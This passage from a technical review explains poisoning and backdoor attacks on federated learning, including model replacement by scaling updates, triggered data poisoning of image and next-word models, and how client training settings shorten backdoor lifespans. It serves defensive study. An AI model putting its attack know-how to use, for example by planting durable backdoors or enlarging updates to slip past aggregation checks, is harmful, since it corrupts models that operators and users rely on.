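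| Malicious clients | Average per round | At least one in a round | At least one in each of five rounds | At least four in a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 61% | 11% |
| 69 | 6.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues use two calculations like these to argue that many published attacks are unrealistic. They say an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of having four or more in a round. This is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in one round, but if it picks ten different clients, 69 are enough.

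They also give the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row as 0.001%, or 0.1 to the fifth power. That is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times running, but an attacker with ten clients needs it to pick only at least one of them each round. The chance of that happening in all five rounds is about 13%. Rare events also become likely over a long attack. With ten malicious clients, the chance that the server picks four or more in any one round is 0.8%, but the chance that it does so at least once in 200 rounds is about 81%.

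Nearly half of the attack papers in Lachnit and Karame's survey place one malicious client in every round, or in every second or tenth round, instead of leaving selection to chance. Placing one malicious client among ten in every round gives the same average as selecting ten at random from a pool that is 10% malicious, but random selection leaves about a third of the rounds with no malicious client. Chen and colleagues object that servers pick clients at random. This criticism is fair for phones, but a fixed schedule is accurate for institutions that all take part in every round.

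In a large system, even a tiny fraction of malicious phones can put an attacker in many rounds. Gboard's 2023 system used at least 6,500 phones per round. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, random selection would put at least one in about 48% of rounds. At 0.1%, nearly every round would include at least one, and the average would be 6.5, but malicious phones would still send only about one in a thousand updates.

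In practice, phones aren't selected uniformly. In Gboard's older system, according to Daly and colleagues, the server was more likely to pick phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times. During one training run, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed. If all of an attacker's phones had been among them, its share of the contributing phones would have been about four times its share of the available ones. The new system removes this advantage by collecting the data first and then using all the uploads about equally often.

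### How long the attacker stays active

The attacks in Lachnit and Karame's survey last from one round to the whole of training. They themselves let the attacker act for 200 rounds, starting at round 1,000, when the model has almost finished learning. They then continue training for 4,000 rounds to see how long the backdoor lasts.

When an attack does the most damage depends on its goal. Yan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* that the first few rounds largely determine a model's final quality, so untargeted attacks do the most harm early. A threat model that allows only late attacks would therefore exclude the more damaging untargeted attacks. A backdoor planted early, however, has more time to fade before the model is deployed.

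An attacker who controls phones may be active throughout training even though each phone takes part only a few times. In the models Xu and colleagues trained, a timer kept each phone out for two to six days after it took part. Training lasted 430 to 3,600 rounds, and no phone took part in more than eight. In Gboard's new system, the attacker needs its phones only while the server is collecting data, which took about six days for a Japanese model. An institution normally stays for the whole project, so a bad one could act in every round.

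### Evidence from real attacks

The dispute over realistic shares rests on estimates rather than observed rates of attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits from surveys and discussions among experts, and Mozaffari and colleagues assumed their prices.

Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which malware poisons Gboard. Their real examples are Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which damaged industrial equipment. These cases show that malware can spread widely or select its targets carefully, but none was an attack on federated learning.

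A lack of reported incidents would be only weak evidence that a system is safe, because operators can easily miss backdoors and small losses of accuracy. With secure aggregation, they also cannot examine individual updates afterwards.

### Two completed threat models

The first threat model below is for a keyboard model trained at the scale of Gboard's Spanish model for Spain in 2023. Gboard's model trained for 1,900 rounds, each with at least 6,500 phones drawn from about 4.2 million, and the phones computed their own updates. The second threat model is for ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

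| Choice | Phone keyboard | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Worse suggestions in general, or a chosen suggestion after certain words | Lower accuracy, including by accident, or a backdoor |
| Knowledge | Settings and aggregation rule; the model only with control of a whole client | Settings, aggregation rule, and the model in every round |
| Control | Data on 4,200 phones, or the whole client on 420 | Data and training program at one hospital |
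| Malicious share | 0.1% for data, 0.01% for whole clients | 10% of clients |
| Sampling | On average 6.5 malicious phones per round for data, 0.65 for whole clients | One malicious hospital in every round |
| Duration | All of training, but each phone at most three times | All of training |
| Real or fake | Real phones | A real member |

The keyboard model uses Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits, so it depends on the operator's ability to keep out fake clients. An operator who isn't sure of this should also test with fake clients making up 1% of the total. That would take about 42,500 fake accounts and put an average of 65 in each round. If enrolment is completely open, even 1% may be too low.

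The hospital model includes only one malicious member because, as Mouri and colleagues argue, breaching several well-protected networks would be extremely difficult. But one member in ten can have much more than a tenth of the influence. Under FedAvg, a hospital with 30% of the records has 30% of the weight. A dishonest hospital could also gain weight by overstating its record count. If one of ten equal-sized hospitals reported 100 times its true count, it would get 100/109 of the weight, or about 92%. The hospitals should therefore agree on the record counts before training and include the largest member's weight in the threat model.

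## How a malicious client's update changes the shared model

A malicious client can change the shared model only through its update. Data poisoning changes the update through the training examples, while model poisoning can change it directly.

### Flipped labels

Label flipping is the simplest kind of data poisoning. A malicious client changes the labels of one class, for example from dog to cat, leaves the pictures as they are, and trains as instructed.

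A network that classifies pictures computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task, the gradient with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$p_c - y_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. Suppose the model predicts a 70% probability of dog and 20% of cat for a picture of a dog.

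| Label on the picture | Gradient for dog | Gradient for cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a dog picture with the correct label raises the model's score for dog, while the same picture labeled "cat" lowers that score and raises the score for cat. The false label produces a larger gradient because it contradicts the model's prediction, but its values for the class scores still lie between −1 and 1, as they do for any example. The client's pictures of other classes add ordinary gradients to the same update.

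Honest clients meanwhile train the model to label the same kind of picture correctly. If a fraction $f$ of clients flip all their dog labels and the data are IID, a model that fits the labels as well as possible lowers its probability of dog from $p$ to $(1-f)p$. When cat is the only other plausible answer, the model switches to cat once this probability falls below one half. With 10% malicious clients, the switch happens only for pictures whose probability of dog would otherwise have been below 56%. With 40%, the limit is 83%. The attack therefore changes the model's answer on ambiguous pictures first, and must flip about half of all dog labels to change it on the clearest ones.

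An early experiment showed even more damage than this when a large share of clients were malicious. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 50 clients and trained a model for 200 rounds with five clients per round. The table shows the model's recall on dogs, the share of dog pictures it classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

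| Malicious share | Recall on dogs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69.2% |
| 4% | 66.0% |
| 10% | 61.3% |
| 20% | 43.8% |
| 30% | 19.7% |
| 40% | 0% |

When 40% of clients are malicious, the calculation above predicts that the clearest dog images would still be classified correctly, but none were. The small number of clients per round may be part of the reason. If 20 of the 50 clients are malicious and five are chosen at random each round, malicious clients make up a majority of those chosen in about 31% of rounds.

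Main-task accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% at this share, although the model no longer recognised any dogs. The drop was small because dogs make up just a tenth of the test pictures, and a model that labels more pictures as cats also gets more cats right. With 10% malicious clients, recall on cats rose by 3 points and recall on the other eight classes barely changed. An operator who tracks only overall accuracy could easily miss such an attack, so recall for each class is worth tracking too.

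It is harder to predict which class an attacker could damage most. Without poisoning, the model misclassified 200 dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds, yet relabeling airplanes as birds usually reduced recall more than relabeling dogs as cats.

Tolpegin and colleagues could clearly separate malicious clients' updates from honest ones when they examined only the parameters used to compute the flipped class's score. This was easier because their clients all had similar data. In a real system, an honest client with hardly any pictures of dogs might also send unusual updates to those parameters.

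### Triggered examples

To plant a backdoor by data poisoning, a client adds a trigger to some of its examples and gives them the label it wants. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, write the poisoned examples as

$$D_{\text{poisoned}} = \{(x + t,\; y^*) : (x, y) \in D'\}$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $y^*$ is the attacker's label, and $D'$ is a selection of the client's examples from the class under attack.

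The gradient has the same form as before, but honest clients' updates now counteract it much less. In the label-flipping attack, most pictures of dogs still carried the right label, whereas every training picture with an unusual trigger comes from the attacker and carries the attacker's label. A large network can therefore learn the backdoor and the main task together. An untargeted attack always conflicts with honest clients' updates, because it tries to make the model wrong on inputs that those clients keep labeling correctly.

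*Federated Art Chase* (2026) sets up a label-flipping attack and a backdoor attack in a system with ten clients that classifies drawings. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabel all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they turn 32 pixels white in the corner of a fifth of their other drawings and relabel those as donuts. The clients train only the last layer, so the backdoor can work only if the fixed layers before it respond to the white pixels in a way the last layer can use. Letting clients train less of the model therefore limits both the backdoors they can plant and what the model can learn about the main task.

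When clients train the whole network, a few triggered examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, whose triggered examples amounted to 1.25% of the clean ones. Across ten combinations of training settings, the attack success rate was between 85.6% and 96.5%, while main-task accuracy stayed between 83% and 89%. These ten were chosen because the attack worked in them, so they don't show how well it typically works.

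The poisoned updates may also become harder to detect as the attack succeeds. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) models this in three phases. Early in training, the loss on triggered examples is high, so they contribute a strong gradient. Their contribution peaks while the model is learning the backdoor fastest, then shrinks towards zero. By the formula above, once the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 99%, the gradient for that label is only −0.01. From then on, malicious clients' updates closely resemble honest ones, so a server that starts inspecting updates at this stage may miss a backdoor that is already in place.

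### Enlarging the update

Data poisoning has to work through the average. If all $M$ clients in a round have equally many examples and one of them is malicious, the shared model becomes

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta_s}{M}\Big(\Delta_{\text{mal}}^t + \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k^t\Big)$$

With ten clients and a server learning rate of 1, the server adds only a tenth of the malicious update to the shared model. In a round of 6,500 phones, the fraction would be 1/6,500.

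A client that controls its own update can cancel this division by multiplying the update first. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. The attacker trains a model $X$ that does the main task well but contains a backdoor, and wants the next shared model to be $X$. Solving the formula for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}^t = \frac{M}{\eta_s}(X - \theta^t) - \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k^t \;\approx\; \frac{M}{\eta_s}(X - \theta^t)$$

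The attacker doesn't know the honest updates, but near the end of training these point in many different directions and largely cancel out. The attacker can therefore ignore them and still come close to $X$.

For example, suppose a model's two parameters are (2, 1), and the attacker wants to move them to (2.3, 1.4). An ordinary update would be (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. The nine honest updates in the round are about equally long and add up to (0.9, −1.2). The server learning rate is 1.

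| Malicious client sends | Length of its update | New shared model |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4), as trained | 0.5 | (2.12, 0.92) |
| (3, 4), ten times as large | 5 | (2.39, 1.28) |
| (0.6, 0.8), the large update cut to length 1 | 1 | (2.15, 0.96) |

If the malicious client doesn't enlarge its update, the second parameter moves away from the attacker's goal because the honest clients outweigh the malicious one. Enlarging the update brings the shared model to about (2.3, 1.4), and the remaining difference from the attacker's goal comes from the honest clients' updates.

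The enlarged update is ten times as long as the others, so a server that can see individual updates would easily detect it. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a fixed length, as the last row shows. Attackers can also shape their updates to resemble honest ones.

With secure aggregation, the server can still detect a crude replacement from the unusual length of the sum, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it has no way to detect a malicious model there. In the example, the sum of all ten updates has a length of 4.8 with the enlarged update and 1.4 with the ordinary one. If honest updates vary independently, the length of their sum grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, while the enlargement needed for a full replacement grows with $M$. An attacker's update that starts out as long as an honest one would then make the sum about three times its usual length in a round of ten clients, and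 about 80 times in a round of 6,500. The server still couldn't tell which client was responsible.

A malicious client with more weight doesn't need to enlarge its update as much. The required factor is 1 divided by the product of the client's weight and the server learning rate. At a server learning rate of 1, a hospital with 30% of the records needs a factor of about 3.3, so its attack would be much less conspicuous than a phone's.

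### What model replacement achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The triggers were natural features of the pictures: green paint, racing stripes, or a vertically striped wall in the background. Only the attacker's clients had pictures with these features.

With model replacement, one malicious client raised the attack success rate to almost 100% in a single round without lowering main-task accuracy, whereas data poisoning in a single round failed. When the attacks were repeated over 100 rounds, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. The success rates were measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three pictures per trigger, so they are weak evidence that the backdoor would work on other cars with the same feature.

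Bagdasaryan and colleagues' second task was predicting the next word in posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The backdoor made the model finish a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. Model replacement reached an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of the clients, or about eight. Data poisoning would require at least 50 times as many, though the paper gives two different figures, 400 clients in its introduction and 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) in its results.

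The attacker multiplied its updates by 100 in both tasks. In the word task, this canceled the division by 100 clients. In the photograph task, only ten clients took part in each round, but the server applied only a tenth of the average update, so the factor was again 100. A smaller factor moves the model only part of the way to $X$, but the word backdoor still had a high success rate with factors below 100. The attacker could also plant ten sentences at once with at least 90% success on each, though this increased the norm of its update.

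The comparison probably makes data poisoning look weaker than it can be. When the trigger was an artificial pixel pattern, data poisoning had a 10% success rate on the photographs, the same as guessing. Syros and colleagues obtained rates above 85% on the same collection. Part of the difference may be because Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained for only 100 rounds, with a server step so small that it reduced every client's influence tenfold.

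*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds, which requires no privileged access to the system. This view is reasonable when the clients are phones, but not when they are institutions, because institutions run their own training programs.

### Why backdoors fade

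The backdoor fades after the attacker leaves, even though honest clients have no examples that would teach the model to ignore an unusual trigger. The parameters that store the backdoor also serve the main task, so every round of honest training changes them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Backdoors fade faster when honest clients' data resemble the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor for striped walls lasted longer than the one for green cars, and that backdoors with rare sentences lasted longer than those with common ones. They suggest that honest clients are more likely to have pictures similar to green cars, or posts containing the common sentences, and so overwrite those backdoors directly. Even one of the weaker sentence backdoors still worked more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

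The model's structure also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In the word model, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and of these, a client changes only the ones for words in its own data. If a trigger contains rare words, honest clients seldom change the parameters for those words, so the backdoor can survive for a long time.

How fast a backdoor fades also depends on how far the honest clients move the model. Early in training, these clients learn common patterns, so their updates point in similar directions. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and partly cancel when averaged. Ten updates of length 0.5 have an average of length 0.5 if they point in the same direction, but only about 0.16 if their directions are independent. The model therefore moves less later in training, and the backdoor lasts longer. The clients' training settings also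 affect this movement, which gives the operator some control over how long a backdoor survives.

The decline isn't always steady. The backdoors in the photograph model weakened shortly after the attack and then recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that most models very close to the attacker's don't contain the backdoor, but later training often leads back to one that does. So a single low test result soon after an attack doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

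Researchers designed some newer attacks, including Chameleon and FCBA, to make backdoors last longer. Lachnit and Karame use both as test attacks, along with A3FL and DarkFed. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The success rates of older kinds of backdoor then declined gradually, but a newer kind kept a high success rate. An operator who discovers and expels an attacker therefore can't assume that further training will remove the backdoor.

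### Early, late and continuous attacks

Attacks on the main task do more lasting damage when they come late. When Tolpegin and colleagues allowed label flipping only before round 75, recall dropped during the attack but recovered quickly afterwards, and the final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones. In rare cases, training took 50 to 100 rounds longer.

When the flipping began at round 75 and continued to the end, the result depended heavily on the last few rounds. If the final round included at least one malicious client, recall on the attacked class averaged 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, than if it included none. When 10% of clients are malicious, random selection puts at least one in the final round about 42% of the time. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the models from several late rounds and comparing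 their recall for each class before choosing one.

Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attacks made in every round, in the middle 30% of rounds and in the last 30%. They trained several kinds of model on handwritten digits for ten rounds, with 25% of clients malicious. In the label-flipping attack, these clients raised every label by one, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. In the model-poisoning attack, they sent enlarged updates that pushed the shared model towards a randomly initialised one. The table shows main-task accuracy for three of the models.

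| Model and attack | No attack | All rounds | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, flipped labels | 86.8% | 61.9% | 85.3% | 74.5% |
| Simple neural network, flipped labels | 94.6% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Convolutional network, flipped labels | 94.5% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 75.6% |
| Logistic regression, model poisoning | 86.8% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| Simple neural network, model poisoning | 94.6% | 71.3% | 83.9% | 70.6% |
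| Convolutional network, model poisoning | 94.5% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 9.5% |

All three models almost fully recovered from label flipping in the middle rounds. Model poisoning did much more harm. After a model poisoning attack in the middle rounds, the convolutional network, a type designed for images, was still no more accurate than random guessing. But only three or four rounds remained after that attack, so the network might have recovered with longer training.

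Mapakshi and colleagues found, surprisingly, that flipping labels only in the last rounds harmed the convolutional network more than flipping them throughout. One possible reason is that false labels produce the largest gradients in a model that has already learned the right answers. The difference could also be due to chance, since they report a single figure for each case.

These results don't refute Yan and colleagues' argument that untargeted attacks do the most harm in the first few rounds, although they seem to conflict with it. Mapakshi and colleagues never tested an attack confined to the first rounds, and Tolpegin and colleagues tested only a mild one that corrupted a single class. A strong early attack could still do permanent damage.

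Backdoors benefit more clearly from a late start. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same sentence at different points in a 10,000-round training run. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

An attacker who relies on continuous data poisoning also needs enough rounds for the model to learn the backdoor. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) varied the start of such an attack on CIFAR-10 from round 1 to round 450. The attack worked best when it started between rounds 100 and 200, with the model close to its final accuracy. Later starts worked less well, probably because they left too few rounds of poisoning.

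If the attacker stays until training ends, the backdoor has no time to fade before the model is deployed. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round can do this, and so can an attacker with many phones. In the keyboard threat model, at least one phone that the attacker fully controls takes part in nearly half of all rounds. If the server accepted enlarged updates, the attacker could renew a backdoor well before it disappeared, even one that lasts only 20 rounds.

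## Choosing the clients' training settings one at a time

Honest clients overwrite a backdoor faster when their training moves the model further in each round. The operator controls this movement through five settings: the learning rate, local epochs, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Most of the evidence on how these settings affect backdoors comes from work that Lachnit and Karame presented in 2025 at CCS, a computer-security conference.

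### Settings in the attack papers

Lachnit and Karame first checked which settings earlier researchers had given the honest clients. They searched a computer-science bibliography for work on federated backdoors and poisoning at highly ranked conferences from 2019 to 2024, and found 182 papers. Of these, 31 proposed new backdoor attacks on systems that train in synchronised rounds. They excluded attacks without public code and attacks on tasks other than classification, which left 15.

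The learning rate varies most across the 15 papers. Seven keep it at 0.1, three keep it at 0.01 or 0.001, and five change it during training, on various schedules. Of the 14 papers with known values for the other settings, 12 have honest clients train for 2 local epochs, 10 use a batch size of 64, and 13 use a momentum of 0.9.

Lachnit and Karame call researchers' choice of learning rate and batch size almost ad hoc, though the batch sizes look more as if researchers copied them from one another. Whether the settings were ad hoc or copied, the papers don't show how an attack would perform against an operator who had chosen them carefully. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also report severe inconsistencies between the settings that different backdoor studies use.

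In seven of the 14 papers, the attacker also has an advantage because malicious clients train for more local epochs than honest ones. In two of those papers, malicious clients train for 15 epochs and honest clients for 2. The honest clients might have resisted the attack better if they had trained for longer too.

The paper that introduced the A3FL attack uses settings that favour the attacker. The honest clients' learning rate peaks at about 0.02 around round 1,500, then declines, and stays at 0.002 once the attack begins. Honest clients therefore take steps a tenth of the peak size when they need to counteract the backdoor. When Lachnit and Karame tested these settings without a defence, the backdoor's success rate was still above 50% at the end of training, 1,000 rounds after the attack.

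A real operator might still choose such a schedule, because lowering the learning rate late in training helps the model converge. But the lower rate also leaves honest clients less able to overwrite a backdoor inserted late in training.

### A model of two competing groups

Lachnit and Karame explain the effect of the learning rate with a model that treats all honest clients as one group and all malicious clients as another. The malicious group has a share $\alpha$ of the weight in the average. Each group has its own loss, $F_h$ for the honest clients and $F_m$ for the malicious ones, and its own learning rate. If every client takes one step on all its data, the shared model becomes

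$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - (1-\alpha)\,\eta_h \nabla F_h(\theta^t) - \alpha\,\eta_m \nabla F_m(\theta^t)$$

Suppose the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, so that $\nabla F_m = -\nabla F_h$. The formula simplifies to

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \big[(1-\alpha)\,\eta_h - \alpha\,\eta_m\big] \nabla F_h(\theta^t)$$

The model moves in the attacker's direction when the bracket is negative, which happens when

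$$\frac{\eta_m}{\eta_h} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

If 10% of clients are malicious, their learning rate must be more than 9 times that of the honest clients. The required ratio rises to 999 if only 0.1% are malicious, and falls to about 2.3 for a single malicious hospital that holds 30% of the records.

Staying within this ratio does not guarantee safety from backdoors. Honest clients seldom have examples with the trigger, so their gradients only partly oppose the attacker's. In A3FL's original settings, honest and malicious clients both use a learning rate of 0.002 during the attack, which gives a ratio of 1. The attack still reached a 95.6% success rate in Lachnit and Karame's tests with 10% malicious clients and no defence.

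They propose two reasons why a higher learning rate for honest clients weakens a backdoor. First, honest updates become larger and so have more influence on the shared model. Second, large steps tend to have a regularising effect, which means that they favour simpler solutions that work on new data. This may make it harder for the model to keep a special rule for triggered inputs.

The size of the updates can't be the whole explanation. Lachnit and Karame set the attacker's learning rate as a multiple of the honest one, so at any given multiple, both groups' steps grow together. An example with one parameter shows what larger honest steps can and can't do. Let the honest loss be lowest at 0 and the malicious loss at 1, with each loss equal to half the squared distance from its lowest point. If 10% of clients are malicious, the two groups' steps balance when the parameter is at

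$$\theta = \frac{0.1\,\eta_m/\eta_h}{0.9 + 0.1\,\eta_m/\eta_h}$$

This is 0.1 when the learning rates are equal and 0.5 when the attacker's is 9 times as high. Only the ratio matters, so an attacker loses nothing if it raises its rate by the same factor as the honest clients.

However, the attacker can't raise its rate forever. Gradient descent on this loss diverges at learning rates above 2. If the attacker stops there, it can hold the parameter at 0.82 when the honest rate is 0.05, but only at 0.31 when the honest rate is 0.5. (An attacker who multiplies its finished update, as in model replacement, can avoid this limit unless the server restricts the size of updates.)

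Once the attacker leaves, the speed of recovery depends only on the honest clients. They need 14 rounds to bring the parameter halfway back to 0 at a learning rate of 0.05, but one round at 0.5. Raising their learning rate should therefore shorten a backdoor's lifespan even when it barely lowers the success rate during the attack.

Lachnit and Karame also ran their two-group model with a very small neural network trained to identify the larger of two coordinates. The backdoor made it give the wrong answer in a region where both coordinates were positive. Higher learning rates for honest clients raised the malicious loss over 200 rounds, and beyond a certain point the attacker gained little by raising its own rate. But the honest clients had correctly labelled examples from the region under attack, which makes this backdoor easier to resist than one with an unusual trigger. The experiments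 with real attacks are therefore better evidence.

### How the experiments worked

Lachnit and Karame trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious. Each round, the server picked ten clients at random and combined their updates with FedAvg. By default, honest clients used a starting learning rate of 0.1, 2 local epochs, a batch size of 64, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

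They used four of the most recent attacks from their survey:

- A3FL optimises the trigger's appearance instead of using a fixed pattern.
- Chameleon trains with a contrastive loss, which makes the network represent pictures with the same label in similar ways.
- DarkFed needs no real training data, because its clients train on a substitute dataset.
- FCBA splits the trigger into four parts, gives malicious clients different combinations of them, and enlarges their updates as in model replacement.

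Lachnit and Karame made two changes to FCBA to fit this setup. The original attack assigned one trigger combination to each of 14 malicious clients, so they had their ten clients choose combinations at random. They also reduced the enlargement when several malicious clients took part in the same round, because several full replacements at once usually made training fail.

Each experiment varied one setting, separately for the honest clients and the attacker, and left the others at their defaults. The results below compare the attacker's best outcomes at different values of the honest clients' setting. For example, "peak success" at an honest learning rate of 0.5 is the highest success rate the attacker reached with any of the attacker learning rates tested. This is a fairer test than giving the attacker a single fixed value, though a real attacker could also adjust several settings together.

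### Learning rate

Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered peak success by 51.8 percentage points for Chameleon, 41.3 for DarkFed and 32.3 for FCBA, but by only 4.3 for A3FL. The longest backdoor lifespan the attacker could achieve fell by 87% for A3FL and by at least 97% for the other three. Much as in the one-parameter example, A3FL's backdoor worked almost as well during the attack but disappeared much sooner afterwards.

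An operator can get part of this benefit with little loss of main-task accuracy. A starting learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same main-task accuracy as 0.05 and noticeably better resistance. Higher rates are riskier on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, raising the rate to 0.5 reduced FCBA's peak success by 19.5 points but also lowered main-task accuracy by up to 20.8 points.

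All these rates are starting values. They decay by 0.1% per round, so when the attack begins at round 1,000 they have fallen to 37% of their initial values. Honest clients who started at 0.2 are then training at about 0.07, and an operator who kept the rate constant at 0.2 would be using nearly three times that. Lachnit and Karame also tested constant rates and found the same trend, with a stronger effect on the backdoors but a larger loss of accuracy.

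The decay also limits what the experiments can show about long training runs. A learning rate that starts at 0.1 drops to 0.002 by about round 3,900. Honest clients used that same rate during A3FL's original attack. Lachnit and Karame's main tests include no attack that begins so late. An operator whose training runs that long could stop the decay at a minimum value, then check whether the gain in resistance is worth the loss of accuracy.

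A high honest rate offers less reassurance against untargeted attacks. In the DarkFed tests with starting rates of 0.1 or more, an attacker who set its own rate too high made training diverge, and main-task accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. FCBA's enlarged updates sometimes had a similar effect. An attacker who wanted to ruin the model would have succeeded. Lachnit and Karame argue that no rational attacker would choose such settings because the backdoor fails as well, but this applies only to attackers who want a backdoor.

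They also tested simple data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds mislabelled examples containing the trigger. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the attack's peak success by 13.2 points and its lifespan by up to 80%.

IBA, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each picture, was an exception. Its peak success fell by 7.6 points, but whatever learning rate the honest clients used, the attacker could choose one that kept the success rate above 50% for all 4,000 rounds after the attack. Lachnit and Karame explain that IBA's triggers can fool a model that contains no backdoor. Further training can't remove IBA by making the model forget it, so lifespan is a poor measure of resistance to this attack.

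### Local epochs and batch size

Local epochs and batch size both change the number of local steps. A client with 500 pictures takes 14 steps at the default settings. Raising the epochs from 2 to 20 increases this to 140. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 increases the number of steps from 6 to 30, although the client processes about the same number of pictures.

Training for more epochs had the largest effect, or nearly the largest, on three of the four attacks. Raising the number of epochs from 2 to 20 lowered peak success by 13 points for A3FL, 62.2 for Chameleon, 35.5 for DarkFed and 27.3 for FCBA. It also shortened lifespans by more than 91%. Main-task accuracy changed by less than 3 points, except under FCBA, where it changed by up to 6.3. The peak success of simple data poisoning fell even more, by 70.7 points.

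Reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 lowered A3FL's peak success rate by only 3.9 points, but it lowered the success rate after the attack by 44.7 points. Raising the number of epochs lowered that later rate by only 15.4 points, even though it added many more steps, so the number of steps can't account for all of the difference. Lachnit and Karame suggest that the extra randomness of small batches also matters. A gradient from 32 pictures varies more from batch to batch than one from 128, and this noise acts as a form of regularisation.

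The smaller batch size reduced peak success by 23.7 points for Chameleon and 67.3 points for DarkFed. The FCBA tests gave no clear result because some combinations with larger honest batches made the whole model fail. Smaller honest batches prevented this failure, which raised main-task accuracy by up to 71 points. For the other attacks, batch size changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

More training didn't always help against IBA. IBA's success rate after the attack was lowest with 5 local epochs and rose with more. It was also lower with a batch size of 64 than with 32. Lachnit and Karame suggest that clients who train for longer on small datasets overfit, learning peculiarities of their own examples, which makes the model easier to fool with specially made inputs.

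Both settings have drawbacks that main-task accuracy doesn't measure. Training for twenty epochs requires ten times as much computation from each client per round as training for two. Slower phones could fail to finish before the round ends, which would exclude their data. Smaller batches need no extra passes over the data, but processors usually handle many small batches less efficiently than a few large ones.

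The loss of accuracy may also be small because these clients' data have a fairly mild skew. Long local training causes more client drift when the clients' data differ more, so an operator with very uneven data should measure the loss of accuracy before adopting 10 or 20 epochs.

### Momentum

Momentum lengthens the clients' steps, so it should act like a higher learning rate. Lachnit and Karame raised it from 0.8 to 0.99 for the honest clients. Peak success fell by 6.3 points for A3FL, 18.4 for Chameleon, 10.3 for DarkFed and 26.8 for FCBA, and the longest lifespans fell by 47% to 85%.

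These effects are mostly smaller than those of the learning rate, and a short calculation suggests why. If the gradient stays constant, a client that takes 14 local steps moves the model 14 times as far as a single step without momentum would. With a momentum of 0.8 this rises to about 51 times, and with 0.99 to about 101 times. The tested change in momentum, from 0.8 to 0.99, therefore roughly doubles the distance, while the tested change in learning rate multiplies it by ten. With more local steps, the difference between the two momentum values would be larger.

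Main-task accuracy fell by up to 24.8 points at a momentum of 0.99, probably because old gradients continued to influence the model's updates after they had stopped being useful. A higher learning rate or more local epochs would improve resistance with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the model's parameters. Honest training restores those that the main task needs, but it creates no pressure to restore those that serve only the backdoor. Malicious updates can restore the backdoor parameters while the attacker is active, so stronger weight decay should matter most after the attack ends.

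The experiments fit this expectation. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered A3FL's peak success by only 1.8 points, but its success rate after the attack fell by up to 35.1 points and its lifespan by 96%. Peak success fell by 4.7 points for Chameleon, 9.9 for FCBA and 14.5 for DarkFed, and lifespans fell by 62% to 100%. Main-task accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points for all attacks except FCBA, where the loss reached 6.2.

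At a weight decay of 0.0001, a parameter that nothing else changes would lose about 4% of its value in the 200 rounds after the attack, assuming the default settings and 14 local steps per round. At 0.001, it would lose about 32%. These are only rough estimates, because most parameters in a real network serve several purposes at once.

Weight decay had no consistent effect on IBA. This again suggests that IBA's triggers rely partly on weaknesses the model already has.

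### Comparing the five settings

The table gives the fall in peak success in percentage points and the fall in the longest lifespan in percent.

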